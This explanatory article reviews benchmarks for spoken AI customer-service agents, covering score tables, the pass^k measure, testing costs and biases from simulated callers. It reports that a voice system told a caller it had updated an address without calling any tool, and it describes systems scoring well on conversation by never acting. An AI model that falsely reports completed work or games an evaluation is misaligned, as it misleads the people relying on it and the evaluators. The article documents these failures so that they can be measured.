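Some of these verdicts are debatable, since a polite human clerk might also say "Sure, take your time", but none of them determines whether the call passes. During the call, the system uses its tools to look up the customer and change the order. After the call, the evaluation program compares the database with the correct final state, and a language model checks that the system told the caller what it was supposed to.

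### The gap between text and voice

Ray and colleagues tested one system each from OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the "clean" condition, callers have American accents and never interrupt, and there is no background noise. The "realistic" condition adds varied accents, noise, interruptions and remarks to other people. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on a single attempt. The text models did the same tasks in writing.

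| System | Shop | Airline | Telecoms | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, text | 81 | 83 | 90 | 85 |
| GPT-4.1, text | 76 | 53 | 34 | 54 |
| xAI, clean / realistic | 48 / 39 | 46 / 36 | 58 / 40 | 51 / 38 |
| OpenAI, clean / realistic | 71 / 45 | 48 / 40 | 28 / 21 | 49 / 35 |
| Google, clean / realistic | 45 / 30 | 28 / 30 | 20 / 18 | 31 / 26 |

The best voice system trails GPT-5 by 34 points even with clean audio, and its score falls another 12 or 13 points with realistic audio. The gap with GPT-5 can't all be attributed to speech, because GPT-5 reasons before it answers and the companies don't disclose which language models their voice systems contain. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason in this way, is only 3 points ahead of xAI's system on average and is 24 points behind it on telecoms. Much of the difference may come from the backbone language model, as in the comparisons of cascades with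 end-to-end models. The drop from clean to realistic audio is easier to interpret because it is measured within each system.

Ray and colleagues also added the complications one at a time on the shop tasks.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 45 | 71 | 48 |
| with noise | 40 | 67 | 46 |
| with accents | 44 | 60 | 30 |
| with interruptions and other turn-taking | 33 | 57 | 52 |
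| all of them | 30 | 45 | 39 |

Accents lowered the score of xAI's system by 18 points, nearly three times the standard error, and barely affected Google's. The smaller differences are less reliable. xAI's system scored 9 points higher with all the complications than with accents alone, which Ray and colleagues describe as partial compensation. Chance seems a more likely explanation, because with 114 tasks that gap is only about one and a half times its standard error.

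Two people examined 91 failed calls on tasks that text models could do and attributed 77 of the failures to the voice system. Reasoning errors caused 29 of these and transcription errors 26. The systems often misheard names and email addresses, even when callers spelled them out. They then couldn't verify the customer's identity or do the rest of the task. In 12 calls, the main error was a hallucination. One system said "I've updated your shipping address" without having called any tool.

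Good turn-taking did not predict task success. xAI's system completed the most tasks, although its lead over OpenAI's is within the margin of error, and it interrupted callers 84 times per 100 turns. OpenAI's system responded to every turn and had the shortest delays, but it correctly ignored only 6 per cent of coughs, backchannels and remarks to other people.

### Scores since March 2026

Sierra's post *𝜏-voice* reports that the best score rose from 30 per cent, for an OpenAI model of August 2025, to 67 per cent, for xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 in April 2026. Most of the benchmark's developers work at Sierra, which attributes the latest 29-point gain to a model that reasons before it speaks.

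Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs the benchmark independently. The table shows some entries from the firm's *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. The firm also has people call two unnamed systems with the same task and choose the one they prefer. It turns these choices into a preference rating, on a scale that sets GPT-Realtime-1.5 at 1000.

| System | τ-Voice | Task success, human callers | Preference rating | Cost per hour of input audio |
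|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1 (high) | 82.8% | 93.0% | 1051 | $4.20 |
| Gemini 4 Live (high) | 75.0% | 90.8% | 949 | $4.15 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 74.5% | 88.3% | 984 | $5.83 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% | 94.8% | 1062 | $4.80 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 38.8% | 87.9% | 1000 | $11.44 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% | 94.6% | 1063 | $0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (minimal) | 26.2% | 74.1% | 1078 | $1.50 |

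According to Artificial Analysis's *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, τ-Voice 2.0 has 50 tasks in each domain, uses GPT-5.5 to play the caller, and produces scores that aren't comparable with those of version 1.0. The table probably uses version 1.0, because its scores for the older systems match those in BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*, a report on Artificial Analysis's first results. If so, the best voice system is now within about 2 points of the 85 per cent that GPT-5 scored in text.

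Scores from different testers are also hard to compare. BestHub reports that Artificial Analysis scored Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 at 52.1 per cent, 15 points below Sierra's figure for the same model. The callers' voices may explain part of the gap, since Sierra keeps its official voices private and Artificial Analysis generated its own from public prompts. xAI could also have changed the model between the tests.

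### Succeeding every time, and the cost of checking

A company that answers thousands of calls needs a system that works every time. The measure pass^k is the probability that a system completes the same task in all of k independent runs. If it succeeds with probability p in each run, then

pass^k = p^k

If a system completes a task 80 per cent of the time, its chance of completing it four runs in a row is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

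For a whole benchmark, evaluators average pass^k over the tasks, so the result depends on how failures are distributed across them. Two systems that both complete 80 per cent of calls can therefore score differently. If one has an 80 per cent chance on every task, its pass^4 is 41 per cent. If the other always completes 80 per cent of the tasks and never completes the rest, its pass^4 is 80 per cent. The second system is much easier to deploy, because it always fails the same tasks and the company can send those to human staff.

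In practice, evaluators run each task n times, count the c successes and calculate the share of possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded:

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With five runs, four successes and k = 3, the formula gives 4/10, or 40 per cent.

These repetitions take time. Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026), in *DUPLEXWORLD*, held 3,825 conversations lasting more than 350 hours in total, or about 5.5 minutes each. At that length, running τ-Voice's 278 tasks four times would take

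278 × 4 × 5.5 minutes ≈ 102 hours

for one system in one condition. At the hourly prices in the table, this would cost between about $86 and $1,170, plus the cost of the simulated caller. Comparing six systems on clean and realistic audio would take about 1,220 hours of conversation. A laboratory that could run 20 calls at once would need about two and a half days, assuming that every system worked at normal speed. This is affordable for many research groups, but it is a lot to repeat after every change to a system.

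### Accuracy against conversational quality

τ-Voice decides success from the task alone and reports turn-taking separately. EVA-Bench, the source of the earlier comparison between cascades built on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, has separate overall scores for accuracy and for the caller's experience. *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)* describes how each scenario gives the simulated caller a persona and an exact decision tree, so that there is only one intended outcome. It began with 50 airline scenarios, including rebookings and compensation vouchers. *EVA-Bench Data 2.0* (2026) added IT support and human resources in healthcare, for a total of 213 scenarios and 121 tools.

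EVA-Bench's accuracy measures check the final database and assess whether the system stayed faithful to its information and whether its speech conveyed the right words. Bhosale and colleagues report that no system they tested did well on both accuracy and experience.

In five of DuplexWorld's six worlds, a caller phones an institution such as a bank or an insurer. In the sixth, Pathfinding, the system guides a pedestrian through a grid of streets. The system has a map and the pedestrian's approximate position, but doesn't know which way the pedestrian is facing, so "turn left" may be wrong. The pedestrian also keeps moving while nobody speaks, so an instruction can be out of date by the time it arrives. To pass, the system must bring the pedestrian to the right entrance by a reasonably direct route.

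Bhosale and colleagues tested five commercial end-to-end systems. Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 did best, passing 49.0 per cent of runs, followed by GPT-Realtime-2.1 with 43.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live with 39.8. The systems ranked in roughly the same order across the six worlds, but the same system could pass 20 per cent of runs in one world and 67 per cent in another. A score from airline calls would therefore be a poor estimate of how well a system serves a bank's customers.

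Grok reached the correct final state in 77.9 per cent of runs, 29 points above its pass rate. Many scenarios also require the system to take particular actions, or to say or refuse something. These checks matter because a system that does nothing leaves the database unchanged, which is the correct final state when the caller's request should be refused.

Bhosale and colleagues point out that a system can also score well on conversation by never acting. Such a system gets near-perfect marks for ignoring distractions and competitive marks for turn-taking. To detect this, they compare the work each system does with a reference amount for the task. Doing too little strongly predicted failure, with a correlation of −0.85. They also found that the systems that conversed best weren't the best at completing tasks, so they report twelve metrics without combining them.

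Neither τ-Voice nor DuplexWorld reports a comparison with a cascade. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems, one of them a cascade. It streamed the same synthesised user turns to every system instead of simulating a caller who can say anything. The cascade, built on GPT-4o mini, scored highest on spoken tasks, with 38 out of 50, but second-lowest on timing. Among the six full-duplex systems, though, those with better timing also tended to do better on the tasks (rank correlation 0.83).

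The test setup favored the cascade in some ways, so the apparent trade-off between architectures is uncertain. In the multi-turn tasks, the cascade received each user turn whole and could not interrupt during a pause. Ten of the 50 items require the system to stay silent while the user thinks aloud, and the cascade did so automatically. Its poor timing might also be fixed with a better turn detector, without changing the rest of the cascade, because it treated half a second of silence as the end of a turn and the test's pauses last 1.5 seconds.

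Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* also includes cascades, such as Deepgram's, which uses GPT-4o mini. It tests them with the vendors' default components, so it shows which product callers prefer, not which architecture is better. GPT-Live combines the two designs. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agent evaluation* describes it as a voice model that passes reasoning and tool use to a second model.

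Other live benchmarks test situations that these leave out. The examiner in Full-Duplex-Bench-v2 tests how systems handle corrections, keep track of people and things, and respond to safety problems. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses only recordings of real people, labelled for five kinds of disfluency, with requests that require a chain of tool calls. It tests six systems, including a cascade.

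*Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when users change their requests while tools are still running. A user may ask for five things, one of which takes a minute, and then cancel one, add another or ask for one result first. The best of five commercial systems obtained and reported all the required results in 55 per cent of such cases. When a user interrupted a spoken report, four of the five systems left out at least 23 per cent of its contents on average.

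*μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts several users in one conversation, each with private goals and permissions. For example, a child may ask for a detour on the way to the airport, but a parent has to approve it. A session succeeds only if the system meets every user's goals without breaching anyone's privacy. The best systems succeeded in 62 per cent of sessions without tools and 65 per cent with them, while every open model stayed below 20 per cent. The capable systems did worse in larger groups.

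### The simulated caller as a source of unfairness

A simulated caller can make mistakes that count against the system. In τ-Voice's error analysis, the caller was at fault in 14 of the 91 failed calls, for instance by hanging up too early. Ray and colleagues see the small share as evidence that the benchmark mainly measures the systems. That is reasonable when the gaps between systems are large. But if the caller caused 15 per cent of all failures, a system that scored 51 per cent would have lost about 7 points to caller mistakes, more than the gap between xAI and OpenAI. The true figure is uncertain, because the 91 calls came from tasks chosen for the analysis and the system might have failed some of the 14 calls anyway.

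Benchmarks differ in how they handle the caller's mistakes. If the caller contradicts its instructions in τ-Voice 2.0, Artificial Analysis discards the call and reruns it, up to three times. EVA-Bench also checks the caller's behaviour before accepting a conversation. DuplexWorld measures how well the caller follows its goal but keeps the score regardless of the result. Rerunning calls removes obvious errors but may bias the results. If a confusing system causes more of these errors, discarding those calls hides some of the confusion.

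The caller in τ-Voice also reads the system's own transcript instead of listening to its speech, so a system that wrote "fifteen" but said something unintelligible would not be penalized. Ray and colleagues reply that their annotators could understand the system's speech in all 91 calls, and Sierra says the assumption may need rechecking as voice models change. The reply is convincing for the three commercial systems, but it would not hold for a comparison that included Kimi-Audio, whose speech often differs from its text.

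Ray and colleagues call their accent results "indicative rather than definitive" because they used synthesised voices rather than real speakers with those accents. Synthesised voices may also differ in more than accent. In the prompts that Artificial Analysis adapted from Sierra's public code, the Bengali caller speaks slowly and sounds far away, while the Chinese caller speaks fast. A system that fails with the Bengali caller may have trouble with the distance rather than the accent. To measure the effect of accent alone, researchers would need voices that match in everything else, or recordings of people reading the same words.

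Simulated callers are also unusually patient and never forget a detail, and τ-Voice's tools return their results instantly. The simulation also pauses the clock, which is artificial, so Ray and colleagues tested this by making the caller respond five seconds more slowly. They saw no harm to the systems' behaviour. Joi-Bench-Task shows why instant tools matter, since most of its failures appeared when users had to wait.

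Even with a fixed random seed, no two systems have the same conversation. The seed fixes when noise occurs, but the caller's words depend on the system's replies. The caller can also interrupt more often if the system talks for longer, because the simulator checks every two seconds whether to interrupt. This is partly fair, since people would also interrupt a long-winded system. But two systems can still fail the same task after facing different difficulties.

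Streaming identical recordings doesn't fully solve this. In InteractionBench, the user's interruption reached GPT-Realtime, Gemini Live and Freeze-Omni 0.4 to 0.8 seconds into their replies, but reached the other systems after 1.6 to 2.9 seconds, because the audio arrives at different speeds. Network delay also raised GPT-Live's timing score, which was 86 per cent with a delay of about 1.5 seconds included and 56 per cent without it. The delay had probably pushed replies that began during the user's pause past the end of the pause.

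Some commercial systems can't use the standard set-up. GPT-Live needs audio at normal speed, so Joi-Bench-Task could not pause the clock for it as it did for the other four systems. In τ-Voice 2.0, Artificial Analysis runs GPT-Live with a different mode of the simulated caller and extra instructions to hand reasoning to its second model. Such adjustments may be the fairest way to test an unusual design, but they mean the systems are no longer tested under identical conditions.

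### Checking against people

Lee and colleagues compared their simulator, SpokenUS, with five general-purpose speech models playing the caller and with human recordings from SpokenWOZ, using the same 100 goals. SpokenUS gave out details gradually, as the human callers did, while the other models tended to say everything at once. Ten raters judged a sample of dialogues for voice, flow and spoken behaviour. SpokenUS averaged 4.06 out of 5, compared with 3.18 for the best of the other models. However, it conveyed every required detail in only 82 per cent of dialogues, and in the rest even a perfect booking system could have failed for lack of information.

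These ratings show that SpokenUS sounds more like a human caller, but not that it ranks systems as human callers would. Artificial Analysis's tests with people allow a rough check of τ-Voice's rankings. Across the 22 entries with all three scores, τ-Voice scores have a rank correlation of about 0.49 with human callers' task success and about 0.14 with their preferences. Gemini 3.8 Live completes only 30 per cent of τ-Voice's tasks but has nearly the highest success rate with people.

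The correlations may be low because the tasks differ, rather than because the simulated caller is at fault. People make simpler requests, such as booking a dental check-up, and most of the systems complete over 85 per cent of them, which leaves little room to separate the best. More than half of the scenarios in the preference test involve no tools, and several entries are versions of the same model. But the first correlation is close to the lower end of the range of 0.46 to 0.72 that Takanobu and colleagues found for text systems in 2020, so a high τ-Voice score is still only moderate evidence that a system will succeed with real callers. A direct test would give human callers the same τ-Voice tasks, and Ray and colleagues plan human studies.

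Human ratings can shift too. SpaceXSI's October launch announcement, *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026), lists a preference rating of 1048 for GPT-Live-1, which has since fallen to 984. The rating depends on who calls and which other models are in the test, so it can't serve as a fixed standard for checking simulators.

Publishing the result of every call would help researchers investigate these disagreements. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau-Voice* page has 8,382 individual results covering all 278 tasks. Researchers can use these to compare systems task by task and to look for tasks that even the best systems fail, where the caller or the answer key may be at fault. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* release had already corrected errors in the underlying tasks, with help from people who used them.
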